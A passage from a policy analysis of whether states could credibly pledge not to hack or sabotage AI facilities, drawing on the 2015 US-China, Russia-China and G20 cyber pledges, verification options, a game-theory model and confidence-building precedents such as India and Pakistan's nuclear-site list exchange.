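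Part of the decline may also be an illusion. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raised the possibility that Chinese hackers had become better at avoiding detection. FireEye's report describes a group that replaced its tools, adding features to avoid detection, after a 2014 publication exposed one of them. Laura Galante, the company's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune that her team still found compromised networks but no longer saw data theft "at such a volume as before". She also said it was hard to know whether the intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were economic, and the pledge covered only intruders who met both conditions.

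Most likely, the threat of punishment reduced hacking more than the pledge did, and some of the hacking that continued was hidden. The evidence cannot show how much the threat and the pledge each contributed, because the indictments, the reforms, the sanctions threat and the summit all happened within two years.

### The accusations of 2018

By 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its 2015 pledge. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese state-backed hackers were still breaking into American companies, a finding that became one of the grounds for tariffs on Chinese goods. In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was violating the agreement but that the number of attacks had fallen a great deal since 2015. Even a smaller number of attacks could violate the pledge, because it banned the theft outright.

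On December 20, 2018, the Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. It accused them of belonging to a hacking group called APT10 and working with China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, APT10 began around 2014 to break into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses, and used that access to reach their customers. The department presented the campaign as a breach of China's commitments. The break-ins started at about the time FireEye's count began to fall.

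An intruder who comes in through a contractor's ordinary connection is harder to notice than one who breaks in from outside, so the case gives some support to the concealment explanation. It also suggests that the civilian intelligence service may have taken over some of the theft as the army withdrew. But no court has tested the charges.

China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and said China never takes part in or supports the theft of trade secrets. Beijing has consistently argued that the United States does worse. In 2014 the state-run Global Times wrote that Snowden's leaks had exposed American "hypocrisy and arrogance". In 2020 a report by the Chinese security company Qihoo on alleged American hacking prompted the same accusation, according to Fortune.

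At the 2015 news conference, Xi asked the United States to raise its concerns through existing channels and not to politicize them. Beijing could also argue that public indictments did the opposite. No study like FireEye's has counted American intrusions into Chinese companies, so there is little published evidence on whether the United States kept its side of the agreement.

### The Russia–China agreement

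Russia and China signed their agreement on information security in Moscow on May 8, 2015. Silicon UK's *China and Russia Agree Not To Hack One Another* describes a 12-page document in Russian that commits the two countries to refrain from cyberattacks on each other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?* notes that the promise, in Article 4, begins from each party's equal right to protect its state's information resources, and that the press widely reported the article as a "nonaggression" provision.

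That label exaggerates. In the commentary *Strategic Friendship in Asymmetric Domain*, the Russian analyst Demidov (2015) calls the agreement a general framework for cooperation. Much of it concerns controlling information at home. Silicon UK quotes a commitment to work together against technology that may "destabilize the internal political and socio-economic atmosphere". According to the Jackson School of International Studies' *China-Russia Cybersecurity Cooperation*, the two governments borrowed much of the framework from an earlier agreement within the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body.

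The promise is also ambiguous in a way that matters for AI facilities. A government could read "computer attacks" to mean only operations that damage or disrupt a system, which would exclude secretly copying files. On that reading, most of the later Chinese activity against Russia would not have breached the promise.

Reports of that activity began almost immediately. The Jackson School cites the security company Proofpoint, which found Chinese-language tools in a campaign against Russian telecommunications and military targets that began in July 2015, two months after the signing, and ran until September. FireEye, which does not rely only on the language of the tools to track these groups, also saw suspected Chinese groups send malicious emails in mid to late 2015 to possible Russian defense organizations and to an engineering corporation that serves the energy sector.

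More reports followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Against Russia Is About Keeping Tabs and Learning* (2022), a group known as Mustang Panda targeted Russian officials with documents about possible European sanctions on Belarus, and another, Twisted Panda, targeted research institutes of Rostec, the Russian state defense corporation. *Divided We Hack* (Ferazza, Melella and colleagues, 2023) examined whether three Chinese groups, including Mustang Panda, coordinated with Russian hackers during the war. It found no coordination and reported that the Chinese groups sometimes targeted sensitive Russian civilian and military infrastructure.

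The New York Times' *China Unleashes Hackers Against Its Friend Russia, Seeking War Secrets* (June 2025) reported that groups linked to the Chinese government had repeatedly hacked Russian companies and agencies since the start of the war in Ukraine. The newspaper also obtained a counterintelligence document from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that calls China "the enemy". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China, Russia, Ukraine, June 2025* (2025) adds that Russia had set up a new counterintelligence program, Entente-4.

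The eight-page document is undated but probably from late 2023 or early 2024. Six Western intelligence agencies told the newspaper it was authentic, according to Euromaidan Press' *NYT*. But it came from a cybercrime group called Ares Leaks, and International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia* points out that nobody knows how the group got it. A Western service that wanted to divide Moscow from Beijing could have supplied it. The document also deals largely with Chinese attempts to recruit Russian scientists, officials and businesspeople, which a promise about computer attacks would not cover. The main evidence that China hacked Russia therefore comes from the security researchers.

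Russian officials have never publicly acknowledged the intrusions, according to the New York Times article reposted by Low (2025). The FSB document also warned officers against harsh public references to Chinese intelligence as a potential enemy, because these could damage relations (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's FSB calls China the enemy* (2025)). Russia relied on China to buy its oil and supply technology for the war, so a public accusation would probably have harmed Russia more than the theft of the files did.

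A victim that depended on the other party for chips, energy or money might likewise keep quiet about a broken pledge on AI facilities. The United States and China are less likely to keep quiet about each other's violations, though President Trump's dismissive response to the Artex intrusions in 2026 suggests that a leader who wants a deal can also drop an accusation.

### The G20 norm

Two months after Xi's visit, G20 leaders endorsed the American rule at their summit in Antalya, Turkey, on November 15 and 16. They affirmed in their communiqué that no country "should conduct or support" the theft of intellectual property through information technology for commercial advantage (G20, 2015). The White House's *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) presents the norm as building on the deal with Xi. Obama said that the United States had drafted the text, according to the Washington Examiner's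 *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*.

The G20 wording differs slightly from the bilateral pledge. Obama and Xi agreed on what their governments "will" not do, while the G20 affirmed what no country "should" do. The G20 text, which Lawfare reproduced, also omits the word "knowingly", so on paper it is stricter about support for private hackers. It does not assign anyone to check compliance or mention a penalty.

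There is little sign that the norm changed anyone's behavior. The group that FireEye watched broke into chemical companies in three G20 countries and was still using the same tools seven months after the summit. Its targets look commercial, although FireEye could not show that the Chinese state directed the group.

The norm did give other governments a commitment to cite. When the United States brought the APT10 charges in December 2018, Britain also blamed China and said the campaign was inconsistent with both the G20 commitment and a promise China had made to Britain in 2015. Without the G20 text, a country with no bilateral pledge from China would have had to rely on international law, which probably does not forbid economic espionage.

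### The three promises compared

| Promise | What it forbade | Who checked | What a breach cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–China, May 2015 | "Computer attacks" on each other | No known joint body; security researchers reported intrusions | Nothing visible in public | Reports of Chinese spying from July 2015 onwards; Russia stayed silent |
| US–China, September 2015 | Hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage | No joint body; American officials and security companies such as FireEye | The threat of sanctions, then criminal charges and, in part, tariffs | An existing decline continued into 2016; Washington alleged breaches in 2018 |
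| G20, November 2015 | The same theft, by any country | Nobody | Nothing in the text | At least one group carried on unchanged; Britain cited the norm against China in 2018 |

Only one promise coincided with a measured fall in hacking, and it was also the only one for which the other side had threatened a penalty in advance. One case cannot prove that penalties work, particularly since the fall began before the promise. But there is no example of a promise that reduced hacking by itself, so negotiators who want a pledge on AI facilities would be wise to settle the penalty for a breach beforehand. The tariffs of 2018 were poorly suited as a penalty for hacking because they responded to many American grievances at once, and China could hardly have expected to get them lifted just by ending the hacking.

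Compliance with a pledge on AI facilities would be harder to measure. FireEye could see a trend because it had 262 cases from many industries. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and in a typical year they might find one or two state intrusions, or none. If the number fell from two to zero after a pledge, nobody could tell from the count alone whether the other government had stopped, become more careful or just been lucky. Governments would have to judge compliance from evidence about particular intrusions.

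There is almost no record of how well states keep promises not to commit sabotage. The US–China and G20 promises did not cover it. The Russia–China agreement did, and the reports of Chinese intrusions into Russia describe spying rather than damage. China may have kept that part of the promise, but it had little to gain from damaging the systems of a partner at war with a country that the West supports.

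## Whether a pledge survives when intelligence on a rival's AI is prized

The US–China and G20 promises of 2015 left most spying alone. A pledge not to enter AI facilities at all would forbid a kind of spying that governments have strong reasons to value, and a sceptic can argue that it would not last:

1. Knowing how far a rival's AI has advanced is worth more to a government than anything the pledge would bring.
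2. Only hacking supplies that knowledge.
3. A victim can seldom prove that a government has cheated.
4. Governments will therefore break any pledge that bans intrusion.

The argument is much weaker against a promise not to damage AI facilities, because a government can keep that promise and still read a laboratory's files.

### What the knowledge is worth

Developers release many of their models, so a government that waits a few months can often learn what a rival's model does by using it. A pledge would also have benefits, such as fewer stolen secrets and less suspicion in a crisis. Sceptics of a pledge may therefore overestimate the value of the intelligence relative to these benefits.

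But a few months can matter when an unreleased model does something dangerous. On December 2, 2026, the NSA announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Straits Times. A joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Officials in Beijing will want to know what the companies found and whether the NSA can already use it, and they are unlikely to wait for a product launch to find out.

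Some governments may fear that powerful AI could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that this is technically possible, but they worry that rivals might believe it and consider a preventive war. A government that would consider war to stop a laboratory would hardly refuse to hack it. Private ownership would not protect the laboratory much either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power.

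President Trump has been unusually open about spying on China. On the flight home from his Beijing summit in May 2026, he told reporters, "We spy like hell on them, too" (NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them*, 2026). He also said that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, who brought up American attacks on China in response. In a Fox News interview in Shenzhen on November 19, he said again that the two countries spy on each other and claimed that Americans do it better. When asked whether he would request that China stop, he replied that the Chinese would ask him to stop, "and I don't know if I'd do that" (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'*). Hours later, he, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration on strategic stability that did not restrict espionage.

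These remarks came two weeks before The New York Times reported the Artex intrusions into American agencies, so Trump was describing spying in general rather than excusing that case. Raw Story's *Trump's boast comes back to haunt him amid alarming new revelations* (2026) cites the Daily Mail as noting that the breaches took place while Trump was in China for the summit. If the hackers were working for Beijing, the visit did not restrain them. In 2015, by contrast, FireEye saw hacking fall just before Xi came to Washington.

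Trump offered no evidence for his comparison and did not mention AI laboratories. Still, a president who thinks his country wins at mutual spying has little reason to sign a ban on it. Beijing, by contrast, does not admit to spying at all. Its embassy responded to the Artex story by repeating that China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities". If China promised not to hack, it would not be agreeing to stop anything it admits to doing. It might therefore sign more readily than the United States, and Washington would have less reason to trust the signature.

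The intelligence is also worth more to the state that is behind, because that state can copy what it finds, while the leader mostly learns that it still leads. The sceptic's claim about value is therefore more convincing for the lagging state than for the leader, which has more secrets to protect.

### What else could supply it

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about a rival's hardware and published models without hacking, so the claim that only hacking supplies this kind of intelligence is too strong. The sceptic can still claim that only hacking shows what a rival's best unreleased model can do. Several proposed substitutes for espionage are meant to provide some of that information.

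The simplest alternative to spying would be for developers to publish test results for their strongest models before release, or let outsiders do so. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to assess capabilities and safety measures. If the evaluators published their findings, foreign governments could read them too, but Beijing would still have to believe that an American evaluator had seen the strongest model and reported everything.

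Consensual monitoring would let a rival check for itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagined the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. A rival would learn how much computing power a developer has, but not what the developer uses it for.

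Inspectors could check what a data center is doing by asking for a record of its work and re-running part of it on other machines to verify the record. Those machines would have to be in a data center that both states trust not to leak the code. A less intrusive method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but it could not usefully join thousands of other chips in training a large model, which requires exchanging far more data. Inspectors would need to enter the building but not to see any code.

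Inspections also pose a risk, since a foreign government would value having people and cameras inside a rival's data center. An inspector could plant the kind of hidden access that a pledge against pre-positioning forbids. The host would have to examine the inspectors' equipment as carefully as the inspectors examined the chips.

Hardware could do some of the work. A chip can estimate its own location from how long signals take to travel between it and servers in known places. The owner could fake the location by extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work the owner has declared, and report only whether they match.

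Sealed testing would be the most useful substitute because it measures capability directly. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. Two governments could agree on a set of tests, run them on a model inside this environment and see the scores, without the developer revealing the weights or the tester revealing the questions. They would also need proof that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state, and noted that researchers still had no reliable way to measure many important properties of AI systems.

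Governments can also learn about a rival's AI by talking to it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talks are how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She also wanted them to help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read her remarks too, and will be careful about what they say in talks.

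The table gives the state of each substitute. The estimates for monitoring and hardware are Scher and Thiergart's from November 2024.

| Substitute | How ready it is | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Possible now, if developers agree | Strengths and weaknesses of unreleased models |
| Inspectors counting chips | Possible at once, if the host gives access | Size and layout of the site |
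| Re-running declared work | Needs a data center that both states trust | Code and training data |
| Limits on links between chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Little beyond what inspectors see in the building |
| Chips that report their location | Needs better protection against tampering | General location of the chips |
| Secure processor beside each chip | One version under two years from a tested design | Almost nothing, unless someone defeats the seal |
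| Sealed testing of a model | Minimal versions close, not proof against states | Almost nothing beyond the scores, if the seal holds |
| Government talks | Under way | Whatever officials let slip |

The talks have produced little information so far. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said before the November summit that the dialogue was meant to cover, among other things, good practice in testing advanced models. He later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A rival can learn something from a government's testing methods about what that government worries its models can do, but less about how good the models are.

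As of 2024, most of the technical methods still needed years of research, and all of them need the other state's cooperation. Inspections of declared sites will not satisfy a government that suspects a hidden project. The sceptic's weaker claim therefore stands for now, because no working substitute for spying shows a rival what the best unreleased model can do. Sealed testing could change that if the hardware becomes secure enough.

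### When cheating pays

A pledge can hold even though victims can seldom prove a breach, as long as both states expect to deal with each other for a long time and would lose something if the pledge ended. A simple game theory model with invented payoffs shows how much proof is enough.

Suppose two states have exchanged a no-entry pledge and decide each year whether to keep it. A state's payoff is R in a year when both abstain from spying, P when both spy, and T when it spies while the other abstains. T is the highest because the spy learns its rival's secrets and keeps its own. The number d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. It reflects impatience and the chance that the contest will be over by then. If a victim proves a breach, the pledge ends and both states spy from then on.

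A state that cheats for one year gains T − R. With probability q, the proof rate, the victim proves it, and the cheat then loses R − P in every later year. Next year's loss counts for d(R − P), the following year's for d²(R − P), and so on, which adds up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

T − R ≤ q × d(R − P)/(1 − d)

Solving for q gives the lowest proof rate at which restraint holds:

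q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

In the table, R is 3 and P is 1. The last column compares each requirement with the illustrative proof rate of 0.12 calculated earlier.

| T | d | Lowest q | Does restraint hold at q = 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 | Barely |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | No |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | No |

In the first row, proof in about one case in nine is enough, so the sceptic is wrong that a low proof rate alone makes a pledge fail. But restraint holds only narrowly. With d at 0.9, it fails once T rises above about 5.2, and with T at 5, it fails once d falls below about 0.89.

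In the second row, the intelligence is more valuable, for instance because a government suspects that a rival's laboratory is close to a model that can break encryption. The pledge would then need a proof rate nearly three times as high. If the remedies for attribution and publication discussed earlier worked, they would raise q to 0.36, which is just enough.

The lower rows show what happens when governments expect the race to end soon. If impatience plays no part, a d of 0.9 means that a state expects the contest to last ten years on average. At 0.8 it expects five years, and at 0.5 two. A government that expects a decisive result within about two years would be deterred only if its cheating were certain to be proven, because little time would remain to punish it. Such expectations are not far-fetched. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI systems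 smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. If both governments knew which year would be the last, the pledge would unravel. Each would cheat in the final year, when the other could no longer respond, so neither would have a reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the start.

The kind of spying also matters, because a victim might prove only 5 percent of the breaches in which an intruder quietly reads email. At that rate, with d at 0.9, restraint fails once T exceeds about 3.9, so it holds only if the intelligence is worth almost nothing.

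The model assumes that a proven breach ends the pledge forever, which favors the pledge because governments seldom end an arrangement permanently. If both states went back to abstaining three years after a proven breach, the proof rate in the first row would have to rise from 0.11 to 0.41 for the pledge to survive. A permanent end is a stronger threat but a less believable one, because the victim would also lose a pledge it values.

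Ending the pledge on an accusation, without waiting for published proof, would not help either. In the earlier illustration, victims accuse a cheating state in 30 percent of years and an honest one in 10 percent. If both states are honest, at least one wrongly accuses the other in 19 percent of years, so the pledge would last only about five years on average. If one state cheats, the chance of an accusation from either side rises to 37 percent. Cheating thus raises the yearly risk of collapse by only 18 percentage points, and the cheating state has less to lose because the pledge would probably have collapsed before long anyway. With T at 5 and d at 0.9, that increase would have to be 30 points for restraint to hold.

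An outside penalty, such as sanctions, could make up for a low proof rate, but it would have to be severe. With T at 9 and q at 0.12, a penalty in the year after a proven breach would have to lower the cheat's payoff by about 36, which equals twelve years of the payoff from mutual restraint.

Even if sceptics are right that governments will break the pledge, it could still be useful. States might spy less often, or only on the most important targets, as Chinese hackers seem to have done against American companies for a time after 2014. But partial compliance is rarely equal, and a state whose lawyers take the promise seriously gives up intelligence while its rival does not. A discovered breach would also do more harm than the same intrusion does today, since the victim could treat ordinary spying as proof of bad faith.

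The two governments would also have to start from mutual spying, which is stable in the model too, as long as a state that abstains alone does worse than one that spies back. Each government would have to believe that the other was really going to stop, and a first year with no detected spying would be little evidence that it had.

### Whether both sides would be better off without spying

All of this assumes that R is greater than P for each government, meaning that each prefers mutual restraint to mutual spying. A government that prefers mutual spying gains when the pledge collapses, so no proof rate will make it comply.

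*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that such a pledge would survive. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now Meta's chief AI officer. They predict a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state trying to dominate others through superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

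Espionage is the first step in this scheme, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to act. The three authors think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. Their example of an escalation ladder goes from espionage to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities.

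If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, governments should not want a ban on entering AI facilities, because neither side could see whether the other was making a bid for dominance, and each would have to assume the worst. They should not want a ban on damaging the facilities either, because it would outlaw the threat that keeps both sides in check. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something close to the opposite of a pledge. They want formal understandings that neither side will put its data centers beyond the reach of attack, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. They also argue against trying to make laboratories secure against superpowers, because it could take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

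Their strategy leaves room for narrower promises, though. They want states to avoid attacking data centers that only run consumer services, so a pledge not to damage those sites would suit them. Their ladder puts the theft of model weights one step above ordinary espionage, alongside covert sabotage, so a pledge against theft alone might suit them too. They also hope the threat of sabotage will push rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spying alone. In one speculative version, an AI system would examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory is building a destabilizing model.

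Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. It requires that states can see into each other's projects and sabotage them, and both abilities could change. Security in the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough to let in rival states. Reports that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the security level meant to stop criminals suggest that rival states could get in today and that criminals may be able to as well. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favor building the capacity for an international halt to dangerous AI development.

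Patell and Guest disagree with the theory about how likely a preventive attack would be. They point out that researchers' estimates vary widely, and they place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end. If states would rarely dare to attack, the threat deters less than its proponents think. Patell and Guest also criticize a later article by Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that rivals cannot trust each other with superintelligence, without considering whether a state could earn some trust through its conduct.

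Mutual sabotage would also worsen Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma, because a spy in a laboratory's network really would be looking for things to break. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an operation. But they also recommend covert attacks, because training runs often fail on their own, which hides the attacker's work. Sabotage will not deter a developer that takes it for an ordinary failure. A developer may also blame sabotage for an ordinary failure and persuade its government to retaliate.

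Whether R exceeds P probably depends on what the spies are after. Rough knowledge of a rival's progress may calm both sides, as satellite photographs of missile silos did, so a ban on acquiring it could leave them worse off. It is hard to see how both sides gain when each keeps hidden access to the other's cooling controls. Stealing model weights hurts the leader and helps the state behind, so their interests in banning it differ. The case for a pledge is therefore strongest for banning damage and pre-positioned access, at least at data centers that nobody thinks are part of a bid for dominance, and weakest for banning the reading of test results.

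### Making the knowledge less valuable

A government could also try to lower T, the value of spying, by giving its rivals less to fear. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it could. They do not discuss espionage pledges, but if China believed this assurance, it would have less need to know exactly what American laboratories had built.

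One way to make such an assurance credible is to ensure that breaking it would hurt whoever gave it, which is called tying hands. For instance, a president could publicly promise to respect other states' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would hold it against him if he broke the promise. Another way is to make the threatening act difficult or impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack certain abilities.

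Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that also apply to a pledge against hacking. First, the balance of power may shift so far that today's penalties look trivial compared with the gains from breaking the promise. In the repeated game, T would grow each year, and a pledge that held when T was 5 would fail before T reached 9. Second, the people in charge may change, or change their minds. A Chinese government that trusted one American president's promise would still have to consider what the next president would do, and Washington would face the same uncertainty about Beijing.

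They add that states normally hold each other to their word because they will deal with each other again, and that this works only if the injured state will still be able to respond to a breach. The model represents this condition with d. A state that expects total dominance within a few years does not expect the injured state to have that ability.

But rivals are unlikely to be that certain. They may doubt that total dominance is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would use it against them. Patell and Guest argue that, given such doubts, even a modest increase in confidence might prevent a war. It would probably not stop the spying, which costs far less than a war and is the obvious way to find out whether the doubts are justified.

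## Confidence-building measures for AI facilities

A government that pledges not to hack AI facilities must give up something it wants to do, and the other side can seldom see whether it has. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) instead involve sharing information and keeping in contact, so a government can send a list, answer a call or join an exercise while it goes on spying. If the list does not arrive, the other government knows at once, without having to trace a hacker, though checking that a list is truthful is much harder.

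Confidence-building measures can benefit even states that expect each other to cheat, because both sides lose if a mistake starts a conflict. The idea took shape in the Cold War. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas traces the term to 1975, when 35 states agreed on voluntary notice and observation of major military activities in Europe. They exchanged notices for eleven years before adding verifiable measures in 1986.

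### Three kinds of measure

States use transparency measures to tell a rival something it might otherwise guess wrongly. In 2013 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia, agreed to voluntarily share lists of their national cyber terms and eventually try to write a common glossary. Without shared definitions, two governments can sign the same text but understand it differently, as Russia and China may have done when they renounced "computer attacks" in 2015.

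Communication measures establish whom governments can contact. The main cyber example is the UN's directory of points of contact, which lists the officials other governments can reach about a cyber incident.

Cooperation measures are joint activities by states. In March 2025, the UN disarmament office, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union ran the first simulation exercise for the officials listed in the directory.

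All three measures help most when the suspected state is innocent. A guilty government can also answer a call, but it will probably deny involvement. The danger of misreading may also be smaller than diplomats suggest. Pleil (2025) notes in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, another Interface study, that no false-flag operation has yet escalated a conflict. CBMs are best understood as a low-effort precaution against a rare event.

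### Adoption and use

Pleil counts six international bodies with cyber confidence-building measures (CBMs). The OSCE began work on them in 2012 and now has sixteen. The Organization of American States has eleven, and the West African bloc ECOWAS adopted three in 2024 but has not yet put them into practice. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, agreed on a work plan in 2015 and began carrying it out in 2018, mostly through workshops. The other two are the UN and CICA, an Asian forum. Of the six, only the UN and the ASEAN Regional Forum have both the United States and China as members.

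UN member states have agreed on eight global confidence-building measures for cyberspace. The first four, agreed in 2023, cover a directory of national points of contact, dialogue, the sharing of national strategies and laws, and joint exercises. In 2024 states added four more on capacity-building, training, the protection of critical infrastructure and cooperation with companies. All eight are voluntary, and none requires a state to refrain from any operation.

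Pleil concludes that states find these measures easier to write than to use. Negotiators sought wording everyone could accept and left the practical details for later. Progress is easiest to track when a measure calls for a concrete step, such as naming a contact. For vaguer measures, Pleil also counted national work that served the same purpose without mentioning the measure, such as writing a cybersecurity strategy. This gives states credit for real work, but some might have done it anyway. Pleil also argues that the meetings themselves build trust, which is plausible but hard to test.

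The UN directory shows how slow the process can be. A 2013 expert report was the first to mention national contacts, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a chapter of UNIDIR's review of the UN talks. States agreed to set up the directory in 2022, and it opened on May 9, 2024, with contacts from 92 states, fewer than half the UN's members. A few weeks later the UN asked all the contacts by email to reply within 24 hours. Dominioni describes tests and an exercise but no real incident in which a state used the directory, so its value in a crisis remains unproven.

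Dominioni also found that states resisted measures they considered intrusive. Proposals for openness about cyber capabilities, compulsory message templates and a council to attribute attacks failed to win wide support. The United States and China were among the states wary of giving companies special roles, such as their own points of contact. Anyone drafting measures for privately owned AI laboratories has to work around that objection.

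### What states said they would accept for AI

In late May 2024 UNIDIR held a closed workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. They scored a list of proposals for political acceptability and likely impact, each on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high).

| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
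| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Start a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found a measure that each state can carry out alone the most acceptable. The proposal with the highest expected impact involved a political commitment, and they found it somewhat less acceptable. Puscas thinks new bodies scored low partly because small delegations fear more meetings. The results are only illustrative, as Puscas stresses, and a gap of a tenth of a point means little. Nobody asked the delegates about attacks on AI facilities, but their preference for talks over new institutions matches what Dominioni found in the cyber negotiations.

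### India and Pakistan's list of nuclear sites

The closest precedent for a list of protected AI facilities is a nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars. After Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, Pakistan began to fear that India would do the same to Pakistani sites. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and their governments signed the agreement on December 31, 1988.

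The text of the *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, is brief. Each state must refrain from undertaking, encouraging or indirectly taking part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. Installations include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant radioactive material. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, point out that the ban has no exceptions, whereas the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect only nuclear power stations and allow that protection to lapse.

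Every January 1, India and Pakistan exchange the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations, but there are no inspections. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help implement the agreement. India feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections, and Pakistan gave way. The agreement therefore provides no forum for complaints, and Mehmood would like a joint commission to serve as one.

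Some critics worry that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Mehmood examined the 1999 lists, the only ones made public, and found that they gave coordinates in degrees and minutes without seconds. He calculates that a listed site could lie anywhere within a circle three to six kilometers in radius. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave only the coordinates of a nearby town.

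The lists may also be incomplete. In January 1992, days after the first exchange, a news report cited unnamed Pakistani sources who said that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed this. Mehmood argues that an omission would not breach the agreement, because each state may choose which sites to list. The text only weakly supports this, since it requires each state to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and mentions no right to select. But the ban on attack covers any installation, listed or not, so the main risk of hiding a site is that someone attacks it without knowing it is there.

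India and Pakistan have never stopped exchanging lists of their nuclear installations, not even after the Kargil war of 1999 or the four-day conflict of May 2025. The exchange on January 1, 2026, was the 35th in a row, according to ABP Live's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List For 35th Straight Year*.

The 2025 conflict raised a question about compliance. Pakistani media showed smoke rising from the Kirana Hills, an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear program, and an Indian air marshal denied that India had hit them. But in August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the conflict, said that a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target, had been looking for Pakistani radars and "must have come and hit one of those hills" (DNA's *Operation Sindoor*). In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency had ruled out a release of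 radiation from any Pakistani nuclear facility, but that did not settle whether a weapon had struck the hills (The Tribune's *Former CDS’s Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India’s Operation Sindoor*).

An accidental hit would not break the agreement, which bans only actions "aimed at" damage. But Pakistan had no procedure under the agreement for asking what had happened, and India did not change its public account for fifteen months. Cyber operations can cause similar accidents because self-spreading malware can travel far beyond its target.

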